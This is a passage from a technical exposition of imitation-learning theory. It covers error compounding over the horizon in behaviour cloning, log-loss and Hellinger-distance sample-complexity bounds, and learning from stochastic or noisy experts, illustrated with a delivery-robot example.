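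The figure of 0.1 assumes that the policy also keeps its error rate of 0.1% in the states it reaches after a mistake. Ross and colleagues prove a bound for forgiving tasks that grows only linearly with the horizon, but it uses the error rate in the states the learner itself visits, and behaviour cloning doesn't control that rate. If a mistake leads the robot into corridors that no demonstration covers, where it makes a one-point mistake at every step, the expected loss is again 4.9 points, even though the expert could have corrected any single mistake at a loss of one point.

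Ross and colleagues also quote an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training it receives the correct previous item and errs at a rate $L$. During testing it receives its own previous output, and the expected number of mistakes over $H$ items is

$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2L)^{H+1}}{4L} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

For $L = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, this is 4.7. The formula describes a sequence in which one mistake makes every later item wrong until a second mistake cancels the first.

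### When no learner can avoid the square

These examples start from a policy with a given error rate, but don't show that a learner would end up with one. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's example perfectly after one expert run. They asked instead how well any learner can do with $n$ demonstrations.

The setting is *tabular*, meaning that the set $\mathcal{S}$ of states is finite and the learner can infer nothing about one state from another. The expert may follow a different rule at each step. A cloned policy copies the expert wherever a demonstration visited the same state at the same step and acts arbitrarily elsewhere, so it can err only in states that the demonstrations missed at that step. If the expert visits a state with probability $p$ at a given step, all $n$ demonstrations miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The state therefore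 contributes at most $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected error, which is below $1/n$. Summing over the states bounds the expected $L$ by $|\mathcal{S}|/n$. When each step earns up to one point, the expected performance gap is at most $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/n$, up to a constant factor.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a world and a deterministic expert for which the expected gap is at least a constant times

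$$\min\left\{H,\ \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H^2}{n}\right\}.$$

A variant of the robot's task shows how this can happen. At each step the robot meets any particular one of $|\mathcal{S}|$ rare obstacles with probability $1/n$. One way around each obstacle is safe, and the other leads into a storeroom whose door locks until the end of the run. Which way is safe depends on both the obstacle and the step, with no pattern. Each combination of obstacle and step has a 37% chance of being absent from the demonstrations, in which case the learner can only guess. At any step, the learner gets trapped with a probability of about $0.18\,|\mathcal{S}|/n$, and when this happens, half of the run remains on average. If such accidents are rare, the expected loss is about $0.09\,|\mathcal{S}|H^2/n$ points.

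The lower bound holds even if the learner can consult the expert during its own $n$ training runs, but not if it knows exactly how the environment responds to each action. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm for that case, MIMIC-MD, that divides the demonstrations into two halves. It copies the expert in every state that the first half covers. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert reaches each state and takes each action after leaving the covered states. In the uncovered states, it chooses actions that reproduce those frequencies. It can recover from a mistake because it knows the environment's dynamics and can calculate where each action leads.

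The gap for MIMIC-MD is of order $|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}/n$. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that the algorithm can run efficiently and that no learner can improve on the power of $3/2$ when there are three or more states. For 100 steps, $H^{3/2}$ is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for $H^2$. The delivery robot can't get this improvement, because nobody has an exact model of where people leave trolleys.

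The tabular bounds remain a standard benchmark. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites them as evidence that no other way of using the same demonstrations beats ordinary cloning by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The paper studies what happens when engineers then improve a cloned policy by trial and error. If the demonstrations omit a useful action that the expert takes only occasionally, a policy that reproduces the observed action frequencies gives that action zero probability, and further practice with the policy won't discover it.

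### Log loss as a fit to whole runs

Foster and colleagues replaced the table with an arbitrary finite policy class $\Pi$ that contains the expert's policy. Policies in $\Pi$ may be randomised, as neural networks usually are, and $\pi_h(a \mid x)$ is the probability that $\pi$ takes action $a$ on receiving $x$ at step $h$. The learner minimises the total log loss,

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{1}{\pi_h(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)}.$$

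A policy that gives the expert's action probability 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.105 at that step. The loss is 0.69 at probability 0.5 and infinite at probability 0. Developers use the same loss to train language models, with the next word or word fragment as the action.

Although each term concerns a single step, the sum measures how well a policy accounts for whole runs. As in Khardon's proof, the world's part of a run's probability is the same for every policy. Call its logarithm $W(\tau)$. For a single run $\tau$,

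$$\log \mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau) = W(\tau) - \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{1}{\pi_h(a_h \mid x_h)},$$

and the sum on the right is the policy's log loss on that run. The policy with the smallest total log loss is therefore the one under which the recorded runs were most probable. Statisticians call this *maximum likelihood estimation*. Here it estimates $\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}$, the distribution of the expert's runs, without any model of the world.

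To measure how good the estimate is, Foster and colleagues use the squared *Hellinger distance*. For two distributions over runs it is

$$D_H^2(\mathbb{P},\mathbb{Q}) = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{\mathbb{P}(\tau)}-\sqrt{\mathbb{Q}(\tau)}\right)^2 = 2 - 2\sum_\tau\sqrt{\mathbb{P}(\tau)\mathbb{Q}(\tau)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum if observations are continuous. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no run in common. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's policy satisfies

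$$D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}) \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The proof resembles the Occam argument. Take a fixed policy $\pi$ and write $D^2$ for its squared Hellinger distance from the expert. For a random run by the expert, the expected value of $\sqrt{\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau)/\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}(\tau)}$ is $\sum_\tau\sqrt{\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau)\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star}(\tau)}$, which equals $1-D^2/2$. For $n$ independent runs, the product of these ratios has expected value

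$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}D^2\right)^n \le e^{-nD^2/2}.$$

If $\pi$ explains the data at least as well as the expert's policy does, this product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity is at least 1 with probability no greater than its mean, so this happens with probability at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. When $D^2$ exceeds $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, that probability is below $\delta/|\Pi|$. By the union bound, the probability that some policy this far from the expert explains the data as well as the expert's policy does is at most $\delta$. The learner's chosen policy always explains the data at least as well as the expert's, because the expert's policy was among the candidates.

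### From Hellinger distance to lost reward

What matters for performance is the probability that the two policies differ anywhere in a run. Let the expert act, and at each step let the learned policy also draw an action without carrying it out. Write $p(\tau)$ for the probability that it would repeat every one of the expert's actions in run $\tau$. The probability of at least one difference is

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^\star}[1-p(\tau)].$$

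When the learned policy acts for itself, it produces each of the expert's possible runs with $p(\tau)$ times the expert's probability. Khardon's argument then carries over, with $p(\tau)$ in place of 1 or 0. Writing $r(\tau)$ for the total reward of a run,

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^\star}[p(\tau)\,r(\tau)] \ge J(\pi^\star) - R\rho.$$

For a deterministic expert, the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies is $2\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^\star}[1-\sqrt{p(\tau)}]$. Since $1-p = (1-\sqrt p)(1+\sqrt p) \le 2(1-\sqrt p)$, it follows that $\rho \le D_H^2$. For example, a policy that gives the expert's action probability 0.999 at each of 100 steps has $\rho = 0.095$ and $D_H^2 = 0.098$.

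Foster and colleagues take a slightly longer route through another distance and obtain $\rho \le 4D_H^2$. Their final theorem for deterministic experts is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Because the gap is proportional to the squared distance, halving the tolerance only doubles the number of runs the robot needs. For two general distributions over runs, the difference in expected reward can be as large as $R$ times the unsquared distance, up to a constant. Using only that weaker relation, the robot would need about 59,000 runs for a tolerance of 0.05, and halving the tolerance would quadruple that number.

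### One rule for every step, or a rule for each

If every step can earn a point, $R = H$ and the new bound grows in proportion to $H$, whereas Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a tabular learner can't avoid quadratic growth in $H$. The two results are compatible because $\ln|\Pi|$ can also grow with $H$. A tabular policy with a separate rule for each step specifies $H|\mathcal{S}|$ actions, so $\ln|\Pi| = H|\mathcal{S}|\ln|\mathcal{A}|$. If the policy uses the same table for every step, $\ln|\Pi| = |\mathcal{S}|\ln|\mathcal{A}|$.

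*Parameter sharing* means using the same rule, or the same network weights, at every step. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of rules available for a single step. The bounds on the performance gap, omitting constants and $\delta$, are as follows.

| | At most one point per run | At most one point per step |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all steps | $\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert/n$ | $H\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert/n$ |
| A separate rule for each step | $H\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert/n$ | $H^2\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert/n$ |

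Going from the left column to the right only changes the unit of reward. If the robot could earn 100 points per run and its owner accepted a loss of 5 points, $\varepsilon/R$ would still be 0.05 and the robot would need the same number of demonstrations. Going from the top row to the bottom makes the problem harder. Under the Occam bound with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a robot with ten on/off sensors and four actions needs about 28,500 demonstrations for a single lookup table covering the whole run, and about 2.8 million for a hundred separate tables.

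The storeroom example shows why. Seeing an obstacle at step 12 didn't help at step 13, because the safe way around it could be different. If the safe way were always the same, the learner would have 100 chances to see the obstacle in each demonstration and could use what it saw at every later encounter.

Sharing parameters doesn't always remove the dependence on the horizon $H$ completely. Neural networks and other classes with continuous parameters contain infinitely many policies, so the proof groups nearly identical policies together. Small differences in probability multiply over a run, so longer runs require finer groups. For a simple family with $d$ parameters, in which the log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, Foster and colleagues find that the finer grouping adds only a factor logarithmic in $H$. For richer classes, the dependence on $H$ can be polynomial.

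They also prove a lower bound for tasks where each step earns up to one point. The proof uses an environment with two states, and each run stays in the state where it starts. A fraction $1/(56n)$ of runs start in the second state. Two candidate experts act identically in the first state and differently in the second, where each correct action earns one point. If no demonstration starts in the second state, the learner can't tell which expert produced the demonstrations, however long they are. For at least one of the two experts, the expected gap is at least $H/(448n)$.

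Each wrong action in this example loses only one point, and the same rule applies at every step. Growth in proportion to $H$ is therefore unavoidable even with small penalties and parameter sharing, and even if the learner can consult the expert. The example contains only two policies, so it doesn't show that the factor $\ln|\Pi|$ is necessary. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists this lower bound and the tabular one as the known limits for deterministic experts.

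### Where the two-step bound loses a factor of H

When both policies are deterministic, $p(\tau)$ is 1 if the learned policy repeats all of the expert's actions in a run and 0 otherwise. Then $1 - D_H^2/2$ equals $1-\rho$, so $(1-D_H^2/2)^n$ in the log-loss proof becomes $(1-\rho)^n$, as in the Occam proof, where $n$ is also the number of whole runs.

The two-step argument also begins with whole runs, since it rules out policies that depart from the expert in too many of them. But it then keeps only the average error per step, and multiplies by $H$ to get back to runs. For any policy,

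$$L \le \rho \le HL.$$

The left-hand inequality is tight if the policy errs at every step of any run in which it errs, and the right-hand one is tight if it never errs more than once in a run. When $H > 1$, no policy that makes errors can meet both conditions, so combining the two worst cases gives a bound that is too pessimistic by a factor of $H$.

For the robot, with $2^{100}$ policies, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the three bounds require very different numbers of demonstrations.

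| Bound | Formula | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occam | $\ln(\lvert\Pi\rvert/\delta)/\varepsilon$ | about 1,480 | about 1,480 |
| Log loss, with its published constant | $8\ln(2\lvert\Pi\rvert/\delta)/\varepsilon$ | about 11,940 | about 11,940 |
| Two-step, constants dropped | $H\ln(\lvert\Pi\rvert/\delta)/\varepsilon$ | about 148,000 | about 1.48 million |

The difference between the first two rows comes from the proof rather than the quality of the learner. Replacing $\rho \le 4D_H^2$ with $\rho \le D_H^2$ lowers the log-loss figure to about 2,960. If the deterministic expert's policy is in $\Pi$ and the learner minimises the log loss exactly, the figure falls further, to 1,480 runs. The expert's loss is zero, so the learned policy's loss must also be zero, and it therefore gives probability 1 to every recorded action. This makes the learned policy consistent, so the Occam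 bound applies.

A deterministic policy that matches every recorded action in every run therefore avoids the factor of $H$ without using log loss, if the expert is deterministic, the runs are independent, and the policy comes from a finite class chosen before seeing the runs. Foster and colleagues prove a version of this for a learner that minimises the number of wrong actions over a class of deterministic policies that includes the expert's. As before, the expert's policy has to be in the class only to guarantee that a perfect match exists.

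Matching nearly all the recorded actions doesn't guarantee good performance over a whole run. A policy that disagrees with 0.1% of the recorded actions may disagree somewhere in 10% of the recorded runs, or in only 0.1% of them. Foster and colleagues show that if a learner gets within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the smallest possible error per step, the performance gap can be as large as $RH\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. If it gets within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the smallest possible log loss per run, the gap grows by only on the order of $R\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$.

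Part of this advantage comes from the choice of unit, because the first $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is an average over steps and the second is a total over the run. Since $1-p \le \ln(1/p)$, the expected log loss of a whole run is an upper limit on $\rho$. The policy that gives each of the expert's actions probability 0.999 has a log loss of 0.001 per step but 0.1 per run, and the per-run loss limits the lost deliveries. Multiplying the per-step average in a training log by $H$ gives the per-run loss.

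One could also minimise the number of recorded runs that contain any mismatch. Foster and colleagues credit earlier work by Rajaraman and others with using this method to prove a similar bound for linear policies. However, the count is difficult to minimise for a neural network, because a small change to the weights usually leaves it the same. Log loss changes smoothly with the weights, and it also extends to experts who randomise.

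The two-step bound is still the right one to use when a seller reports only an error rate per step. A policy with 99.9% accuracy per step on fresh demonstrations could still lose up to 10% of the deliveries the expert would have made. The buyer should ask what fraction of those demonstrations the policy matched from start to finish. If it matched 99% of all such runs, it would lose at most 1% of deliveries, however many steps each one takes.

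### Experiments with longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon in four simulated tasks. In each, the expert was a neural network, and the learner was a network of the same design that started from random weights and was trained on the expert's runs with log loss. Because the two networks shared a design, it is reasonable to assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average was at most 1 whatever the length of the run.

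In Walker2d, the policy controls the joints of a two-legged figure that has to walk to the right. In BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies, the policy receives the screen image. The researchers chose these tasks because a longer run doesn't require a more complicated policy. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and found that the performance gap was largely independent of it. In BeamRider the gap even shrank slightly in longer runs, perhaps because these contain more recorded actions.

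The third task, Car, is a grid with several lanes. The car moves forward at every step, can change lanes to avoid obstacles, and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches its goal. With the number of demonstrations held fixed, the gap grew slightly with the horizon. In the last task, a small language model receives an unfinished string with three types of bracket and has to close all the open ones in the right order, which makes the string a *Dyck word*. Here the gap clearly grew with the number of symbols the model had to write.

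The growth doesn't contradict the theorem, since longer strings may require a more complex policy, which would increase $\ln|\Pi|$. To check this, the researchers multiplied the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices as a rough measure of its complexity. The logarithm of this product grew considerably with the length of the strings and much less with the length of the Car task. This fits their explanation but supports it only weakly, because it compares just two tasks and the product is a stand-in for $\ln|\Pi|$. In bracket matching, the gap grew even though the transformer used the same weights for every symbol, so parameter sharing alone doesn't make the gap independent of length.

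The theorem, read literally, does not cover Walker2d. Its actions are real numbers, and two different networks will almost never output exactly the same ones, so they differ in practically every run. This makes $\rho$ close to 1 and the bound useless. The good result must have another cause, such as the walker's tolerance of small deviations.

The experiments also provide little evidence that log loss beats the alternatives. On Walker2d and Car, training with squared error gave similar performance. On BeamRider, squared error failed even with 500 demonstrations, but the researchers suspect that numerical problems or poorly chosen training settings were the cause.

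In one training run on Walker2d, with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps each, log loss was a better indicator of progress than squared error. Log loss on held-out demonstrations closely tracked the learner's average reward during training, while some versions of the policy had almost the same held-out squared error but different rewards. Cowling's robot-arm study found a weaker connection between held-out error and success, but it compared different types of network on a physical arm, which is a harder test than following one network through training in an unchanged simulation.

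Later work has begun to extend the run-level analysis to cases like Walker2d. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) study policies that round continuous actions to a finite set of values, as many robot models do. Using maximum likelihood over whole runs, they rederive the rate $H\ln|\Pi|/n$ for deterministic experts. Rounding adds a second error that doesn't shrink with more demonstrations, because the robot executes the rounded action where the expert executed the original. They show that this error grows at most polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the rounded policy responds smoothly to small changes in the state.

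## Experts who randomise or make mistakes

Suppose the recordings show the expert turning left at a junction in 95% of runs and right in the other 5%, with the same view each time. The expert may be varying the route on purpose. A *stochastic expert* like this chooses at random as part of the policy, so a good copy should also turn right in 5% of runs. Alternatively, the expert may always mean to turn left, but a sticky joystick sometimes sends the robot right. A *noisy expert* like this makes errors that the learner should not copy, and the guarantee compares the learner with the error-free policy. The two cases can produce identical recordings, but the number of demonstrations needed can differ by a factor of billions.

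### Where the deterministic proofs break

Khardon's proof fails for a stochastic expert because the expert's random choices also affect the probability of a run. The learner may also have no policy to return, because no deterministic policy is consistent with recordings in which the expert turns both left and right after the same history.

Part of the guarantee for log loss still holds when the expert randomises. The proof that it finds a policy close to the expert in Hellinger distance does not require a deterministic expert, so $D_H^2 \le 2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ still holds. The problem is the conversion to lost reward, which uses the probability $\rho$ that the expert and the learner differ somewhere in a run. As Foster and colleagues point out, two copies of the same random policy can choose different actions. If the expert tosses a fair coin at each of three junctions and the learner has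 copied this policy perfectly, they make the same three choices only one time in eight, so $\rho = 7/8$ although the performance gap is zero.

With a noisy expert, log loss has a different problem because it trains the policy to copy the expert's mistakes too. If the joystick slips on 5% of steps, only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$ of 100-step runs contain no slip. If every slip loses the parcel, a perfect copy of the recorded behaviour delivers fewer than 1% of parcels.

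### A bound for experts who randomise

Some of an expert's coin tosses matter more than others. Passing a trolley on the left or the right may make no difference, while a choice between two routes may decide the delivery. Let $Q_h(x,a)$ be the expected reward from step $h$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$ and the expert makes all later choices. Let $V_h(x)$ be the average of $Q_h(x,a)$ over the expert's own choice of $a$. Foster and colleagues define the expert's variance as

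$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}^{\pi^\star}\left[\left(V_h(x_h) - Q_h(x_h,a_h)\right)^2\right].$$

It is zero for a deterministic expert and for one who randomises only between equally good actions. Although it is a sum over $H$ steps, it never exceeds the variance of a run's total reward, which is at most $R^2$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy that minimises log loss satisfies

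$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{12\,\sigma^2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + C\,R\log(n)\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The 12 comes from multiplying two constants given in the paper. The paper does not give a value for $C$.

The proof adds up $V_h - Q_h$ over a run to get a total $\Delta$, which measures how far the choices in that run fell short of the expert's average choice. In the learner's runs, the mean of $\Delta$ is exactly the performance gap. In the expert's runs, its mean is 0 and its variance is $\sigma^2$. A general inequality for any two distributions then limits how far apart the two means can be:

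$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\Delta]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}}[\Delta]\right| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}[\Delta^2]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}}[\Delta^2]\right)D_H^2(\mathbb{P},\mathbb{Q})}.$$

The remaining step is to bound $\Delta^2$ in the learner's runs, where many small shortfalls could add up over a long horizon. In the expert's runs, the running total rarely exceeds a modest multiple of $R$, however long the horizon. Foster and colleagues use this fact to cut off the sum in the rare runs where it grows larger, and correcting for the cutoff produces the second term of the bound.

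Because of the square root in the first term, halving the performance gap takes four times as many runs. Suppose the left-hand route always leads to a delivery and the right-hand route never does. An expert who goes left 90% of the time and a policy that goes left 85% of the time differ by 0.05 in performance, but their squared Hellinger distance is only 0.0058. When the difference in frequency is small, the squared distance is proportional to the square of that difference. The squared distance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. A deterministic expert is easier to copy because a single mismatch is enough to rule a policy out.

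### The robot's sample size with a stochastic expert

If the expert delivers 90% of parcels, the variance of the reward is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, so $\sigma^2 \le 0.09$. For $2^{100}$ policies, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, keeping the first term within $\varepsilon$ takes about 31,900 runs. The second term is then $0.024\,C$, which is about half of $\varepsilon$ even if $C = 1$, so the bound doesn't guarantee that 31,900 runs are enough.

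When runs can only succeed or fail, the unknown constant can be avoided, because the Hellinger distance between two policies' success rates can't exceed the distance between their distributions over whole runs. A policy that delivers less than 85% of the parcels is at a squared distance of more than 0.00577 from an expert that delivers 90%, and $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ falls below this value at about 25,600 runs. For an expert that delivers about half of the parcels, the number of runs rises to 59,000. With a deterministic expert, the robot needed 1,480 runs.

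These figures allow for the expert's choices causing all the variation in success, but often the blocked corridors will cause most of it. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin once per run to choose between a route that succeeds 95% of the time and one that succeeds 85% of the time. Then $\sigma^2 = 0.05^2 = 0.0025$, and the first term requires only about 890 runs. The second term now dominates, and we can't calculate it without knowing $C$.

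The dependence on $\sigma$ is unavoidable in general. For tasks in which each step earns up to one point, and for any $\sigma^2$ between $H$ and $H^2$, Foster and colleagues construct a world with three states, two actions and two candidate policies, where every learner has at least a 1/8 chance of a gap of order $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$, even if it can consult the expert during training. When $\sigma^2 = H^2$, the number of runs needed to keep the gap below a fixed number of points grows as $H^2$, even with a single rule for all steps, whereas with a deterministic expert it would grow as $H$. The number of runs also grows linearly in $H$ if no single choice changes the expected total by more than about a point in either direction, because $\sigma^2$ is then at most of order $H$. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* gives a lower bound for learners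 that also interact with the environment, which generally depends on the largest variance of any policy in the class instead of the expert's own.

The $1/n$ rate that Rajaraman and colleagues found for stochastic experts in small tabular environments does not contradict this, because it describes the average gap over many repetitions of training. With an unbiased estimate of the expert's action frequencies, some learners do slightly better than the expert and others slightly worse. These differences largely cancel in the average, but that does not reduce the gap for any single trained learner.

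### When the expert's hand slips

Sriraman and colleagues model a noisy expert as a mixture. At each step, the recorded action comes from

$$\pi^\star_\eta(a \mid x) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^\star(a \mid x) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid x),$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the clean expert, $\eta$ is the rate of corruption and $\nu$ is the distribution of corrupted actions, which may depend on the state. The robot really carries out the corrupted action, and the run continues from wherever that leads.

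Suppose for now that the learner knows $\eta$ and $\nu$. It can then compute the noisy version $\pi_\eta$ of every candidate $\pi$, choose the candidate whose noisy version has the smallest log loss, and run it without the noise. The usual argument shows that $\hat\pi_\eta$ is close to $\pi^\star_\eta$. The guarantee, however, has to compare $\hat\pi$ with $\pi^\star$. For deterministic policies, the paper's Theorem 6, in the version with explicit constants, gives

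$$D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star},\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}) \le \frac{2(1+\eta)}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}}\, D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star_\eta},\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi_\eta}).$$

The informal statement in the paper's introduction misprints the exponent, which is $H+2$ in the theorem and its proof. The proof works backwards from the last step. Noise shrinks the difference between two policies' actions at any one step by a factor of $(1-\eta)^2$, and each further step shrinks it by at most another factor of $1-\eta$, because the difference appears only in runs that reach that step.

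If all policies in the class are deterministic, the bound requires the following numbers of runs for the robot, again with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

| Corruption rate $\eta$ | 100-step runs with no corruption | $(1-\eta)^{-102}$ | Runs required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 2.8 | 8,300 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 187 | 581,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 5 billion | 8 billion | 27 trillion |

Most of the growth occurs because uncorrupted runs are rare. At $\eta = 0.05$, an engineer who could recognise every slip and discard the affected runs would still have to record about 169 runs for each one kept.

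This growth can actually occur, for example in a corridor where any slip during the first 99 steps sends the robot through a one-way door into a storeroom. At step 100 the expert chooses between two offices, and a clean expert always reaches this choice. Two candidate policies differ only in which office they choose. At $\eta = 0.05$, one recorded run in 160 reaches the choice, and at $\eta = 0.2$, one in 4 billion. A learner whose demonstrations all end in the storeroom can only guess which office the expert would choose. Even a run that reaches the offices isn't conclusive, because the last choice may itself be a slip. Sriraman and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the comparison between clean and noisy distances can lose a factor of $(1-\eta)^{-(H+1)}$, almost exactly what their upper bound allows.

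They also prove that in some worlds every offline learner needs on the order of $\eta\kappa(1-\eta)^{-(H+1)}/\varepsilon$ runs, where $\kappa \ge 1$ measures how strongly the noise can mask rare actions. As stated, this theorem covers only tiny tolerances, below about 0.00006 when $H = 100$. The corridor example doesn't have that restriction, but it depends on slips being irreversible. If the robot could turn round and carry on, a run with a slip would still show what the expert does later, and the robot might even learn from it how to recover.

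### Letting the learner drive

In the corridor example, the harm came from where the expert's slip sent the robot, not from the wrong label in the record. Their remedy removes this harm by letting the learner control the robot. At each state the learner reaches, the noisy expert names an action, which the robot records but doesn't carry out. A slip then makes one label wrong but doesn't affect the rest of the run.

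Write $\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi,\pi'}$ for the distribution of states and labels when $\hat\pi$ drives and $\pi'$ supplies the labels. For deterministic policies, Sriraman and colleagues prove that, up to a constant,

$$D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\pi^\star},\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}) \lesssim \frac{1+\eta}{(1-\eta)^2}\, D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi,\pi^\star_\eta},\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi,\hat\pi_\eta}).$$

The exponent no longer depends on the horizon. At $\eta = 0.2$, the factor $(1-\eta)^{-2}$ is about 1.6, compared with 8 billion in the offline bound. The inequality holds because two policies can produce different runs only if they choose different actions in some state that the learner reaches, and the labels cover exactly those states.

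This theorem also covers transcription errors if the two policies are exchanged. When the expert drives correctly and only the written record is wrong, the states are those of clean runs, and the same small factor applies to ordinary offline data. When assessing a noisy data set, it therefore matters whether the robot carried out the wrong actions or they were only written down.

Hellinger distance over whole runs is awkward to minimise, because it doesn't split into a sum over steps. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_P[\log(P/Q)]$, does, and it is never smaller than the version of the squared Hellinger distance that Sriraman and colleagues use. This gives a practical loss:

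$$\mathbb{E}^{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^\star_\eta(\cdot \mid x_h)\,\middle\|\,\hat\pi_\eta(\cdot \mid x_h)\right)\right].$$

The theorem also holds if the two policies in the divergence are swapped, which gives the "reverse" version of the loss. Language model researchers call this kind of method *on-policy distillation*. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model scores each *token* (word or word fragment) in that answer.

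### From a polynomial bound to one without the horizon

A good loss doesn't yet say how many runs a learner needs. For that, Sriraman and colleagues analyse an algorithm called NAIL. It gives every policy in the class an equal weight, drives with the weighted mixture, and asks the noisy expert to label the run. Policies whose noisy versions gave those labels a high probability gain weight, and the process repeats. At the end, NAIL returns the mixture from a randomly chosen round. If the clean expert is deterministic, the expected gap is at most of order

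$$\frac{RH}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}}.$$

The required number of runs therefore grows with $H^2$ instead of exponentially. For the robot at $\eta = 0.05$, leaving out the unknown constant, the formula gives about 300 million runs, far more than the 581,000 of the offline bound. The polynomial bound is smaller only at higher corruption rates or over longer runs. At $\eta = 0.2$, it gives about 430 million runs, compared with 27 trillion for the offline bound.

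One way to get a horizon-free bound is to assume that noise doesn't hide rare but deliberate actions. If the expert turns right on purpose once in a thousand visits and slips to the right once in ten, the labels provide very little information about the deliberate turns. The condition, called *$\kappa$-domination*, is that the probability under $\nu$ of any action that either of two policies ever takes is at most $\kappa$ times their combined probability of taking it. Deterministic policies always satisfy it with $\kappa = 1$. Under this condition, an algorithm that tests each policy on its own runs needs a number of runs that doesn't grow with $H$ but is proportional to $|\Pi|$, which is more than $10^{30}$ for the robot. Without the condition, some growth with $H$ is unavoidable for experts that randomise, even when the learner drives.

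A more useful result assumes that the clean expert is deterministic, that $\eta$ is at most a known limit $\alpha$, and that no single action receives more than a share $q$ of the noise, with $\alpha(1+q) < 1$. The algorithm, NAILGUN, gives each policy a weight, and in each state the robot takes the action whose supporting policies have the most total weight. Whenever a policy's choice matches the noisy label, NAILGUN multiplies that policy's weight by a fixed number.

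For example, let $\alpha = 0.2$ and let slips be spread evenly over the robot's four actions, so that $q = 0.25$. The multiplier is then 4. The label is the clean expert's action with probability at least 0.8 and any particular wrong action with probability at most 0.05. If the vote goes wrong anywhere in a run, policies holding at least half the weight disagreed with the clean expert in that run. On average, each of them loses at least 45% of its weight relative to the expert's policy. This can't happen often before the expert's policy wins the vote, however long the runs are. The expected gap is at most

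$$\frac{4R\ln|\Pi|}{n\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha}-\sqrt{\alpha q}\right)^2},$$

which is 0.05 at about 12,300 runs. The figure limits the average gap over repeated training, so it is a weaker promise than 99% confidence in a single robot. It also assumes that somebody will label all 100 states of every run.

### What the learner has to know about the noise

Unlike NAILGUN, the other results require the values of $\eta$ and $\nu$, which no amount of data can determine. At the junction where the expert turns right 5% of the time, the labels perfectly fit a clean policy of always turning left with a 5% slip rate, a policy of deliberately turning right 5% of the time with no slips, and any division of the 5% between intention and error. Sriraman and colleagues give a one-step example of this kind to show that the clean expert may be impossible to identify, even when the learner can request unlimited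 labels.

Outside knowledge of $\eta$ and $\nu$, perhaps from a separate test of the joystick, settles the question. NAILGUN instead relies on the assumptions that the clean expert never randomises and that slips are not too frequent or too concentrated, so that the most common label in each state is the right one. This fails if the errors are systematic, for instance if the expert misreads one sign most of the time. A seller who claims that a robot outperforms its noisy demonstrator should be able to say which of these assumptions the claim relies on.

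### Experiments with noisy teachers

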